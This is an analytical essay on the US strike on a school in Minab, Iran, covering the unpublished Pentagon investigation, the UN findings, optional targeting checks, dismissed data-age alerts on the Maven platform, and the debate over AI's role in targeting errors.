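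On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation into the school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 24 July, Senator Tim Kaine asked in a letter, available on the U.S. Senate website, why the school had stayed on the target list and who still had to sign the report. He requested answers by 14 August. The Pentagon had still not released the investigation in late September and does not appear to have done so by early December. It has not announced that anyone has been disciplined or charged.

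If officials understood the error within days, the remaining opacity is due to secrecy, not a neural network that nobody can interpret, and the government could end it by publishing its report. The UN mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply.

The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and concluded that the United States had acted recklessly (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The White House dismissed the findings, and the State Department said it gave them no credibility. *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) argues from a different position that the mission could have made a more convincing case.

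"Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would use. A prosecutor would also need a particular person to charge, and on the reported facts the relevant knowledge was spread across several people. The analyst who wrote the note in 2019 knew that the building had changed but did not choose targets in 2026. Whoever bypassed the alerts knew that some records were old, but may not have known that one of them described a school. The officers who drew up the coordinates may have known neither. Bo thinks a prosecutor could overcome this problem. She accepts that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure to verify can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. In her view, the failure in Minab was so obvious that the staff could hardly deny that they accepted the risk.

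That argument is stronger against someone who dismissed a warning about this building than against someone who approved a thousand old records without checking them. Only the unpublished investigation could show which happened. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC, so a trial would most likely have to be in an American court.

### Doctrine: rules that staff could skip

American doctrine contained several checks that could have caught the error. A former DIA analyst said in a Sky documentary, cited by Woodcock and Dorsey, that staff were supposed to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. The school's entrances had changed about ten years before the strike, so on that schedule staff should have checked the record at least twice. The analyst alleged that many records went years without review, and that leaders knew this and considered it acceptable.

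Commanders could also ask for target vetting, in which specialists check the intelligence behind a nomination. Vetting is optional, and nobody has said publicly whether Central Command requested it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Albergotti's sources said reviewers also check planned targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send anything odd to software that compares satellite images. Reviewers may not notice that a site has changed if they see only one image, taken after the change.

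The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to prevent such deaths. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, writes that the Pentagon hired about 166 people under a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm and that its present leadership eliminated their positions. At Central Command, a team of ten shrank to one, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which repeats ProPublica's reporting. A few posts came back during the war. A team of ten could have used the weeks of planning to find the schools and clinics beside military bases, though it could not have checked every target in Iran.

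A compulsory check of every fixed target against a recent image would probably have stopped the strike. It also looks feasible. At 30 minutes per target, 20 reviewers on 12-hour shifts could have checked all 5,000 targets from the first four days in about ten and a half days. Proper image analysis may take longer than 30 minutes per target, and the United States may have lacked trained people. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career over two decades. But he also saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

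### Law: a duty without an enforcer

Doctrine left checking the target optional, but the law required it. The check was plainly feasible, because the building could not move and Washington helped choose the date the war began. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Human Rights Watch concluded in March that the reported findings showed a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

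Attacking the base next door successfully did not require hitting the school. Human Rights Watch noted that nobody had offered evidence of a military objective in or near the school grounds. Even under severe time pressure, a commander could have excluded one doubtful building from the strike.

Albergotti writes that military lawyers scrutinise Central Command's target list and would have removed the compound's school if anyone had identified it as a school. The lawyers presumably reasoned correctly from a false entry. A lawyer who asked for the date of the last image, and refused targets with old ones, might have saved the school, but the published rules did not require anyone to ask.

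A weapons review of Maven would probably have made no difference, because a careful staff could lawfully use software that displays an old record. After the strike, the law should have led to an investigation, punishment for anyone guilty, and reparation. So far it has led only to an investigation, which has not been published. Crootof adds that if the strike counts as an accident rather than a wrongful act, neither international nor American law gives the families a remedy.

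Some of the delay is normal. Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this body of law is poorly suited to giving the public quick answers after an attack kills civilians. That was a fair reason for caution in March. But Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) still had to work from whatever evidence was available in mid-November, when they assessed whether the strike was unlawful in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*.

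### Design: an alarm that people could dismiss

According to CNN, the platform warned users that the intelligence was old. This was the right kind of safeguard for engineers to build, but it was weak because staff could proceed despite it. Bo says that platforms of this type can flag the age of data and prompt staff to fetch newer images.

The alerts may also have been too common to be useful. If the former DIA analyst is right that most records were overdue for review, age warnings would have appeared on a large share of the Iranian targets. A warning that appears on 800 of 1,000 files doesn't help staff identify which one is a school. A more specific message, such as "a business directory lists a primary school at this address", would be rarer and much harder to ignore.

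Two changes would probably have stopped the strike. The first would link the analyst's tool to the target database, so that a note about a change of use suspends the target until someone resolves the note. The second would block strikes on any fixed target without a recent image unless a named senior officer lifted the block. The second would have worked even if the analyst had never written the note. A commander determined to keep to schedule could still have lifted the block repeatedly, but would have had to sign each time.

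The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes the military has since made to Maven. The software can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building is civilian. Central Command also uses more public information and has tightened its reviews before strikes. But Maven still cannot correct the official database, so if an analyst dismisses its warning, the false record will still be there in the next campaign.

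### Human error, faster error or too little AI?

Albergotti blames the people who gathered the intelligence and built the target list. This explanation of where the error began fits the evidence best. American forces have made similar mistakes without modern AI. In 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on maps and databases that did not show its new location. But "human error" is misleading if it suggests a single analyst's mistake. An analyst reportedly got it right in a note that the organisation failed to act on for seven years. Crootof's description, a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, is more accurate.

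Woodcock and Dorsey accept that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but argue that it moved that intelligence into operations at unprecedented speed and left fewer chances to check it. Software presents a long list of targets through one smooth interface. In their view, this removes the friction that gives people room for doubt and legal assessment. The figures they cite work out at about 52 targets an hour, or one every 69 seconds, for four days.

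This account of a general danger is convincing, but it goes beyond the evidence about Minab. The school was a fixed site that staff had probably listed years earlier, and missiles hit it on the first morning, after weeks of planning. Nobody has shown that AI shortened the time available to check it. The argument could still be right indirectly. The military could plan thousands of strikes for the first days partly because software did so much of the work, and the length of that list may be why checking each record seemed to take too long. A log showing how many targets were in the queue when staff dismissed the alerts would do much to settle this.

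Others draw the opposite lesson. Albergotti writes that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. Such a search might well have saved the school. It would cost almost nothing, and militaries should run one on every fixed target, but no published test has measured how many schools it would miss or how many barracks it would wrongly flag.

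The larger difficulty is that people and machines had reportedly detected the problem already. The analyst had written the note, the platform had flagged the data as old, and one of CNN's sources said that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes. Another correct warning would help only if someone were required to act on it.

People approved the strike on Minab, which supports the doubts about human approval that witnesses raised before Congress in September. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about how the department uses AI in targeting and what protects civilians from it. The most useful questions about Minab would be who could dismiss the alerts, who did, and how many other targets that person had to clear that day.
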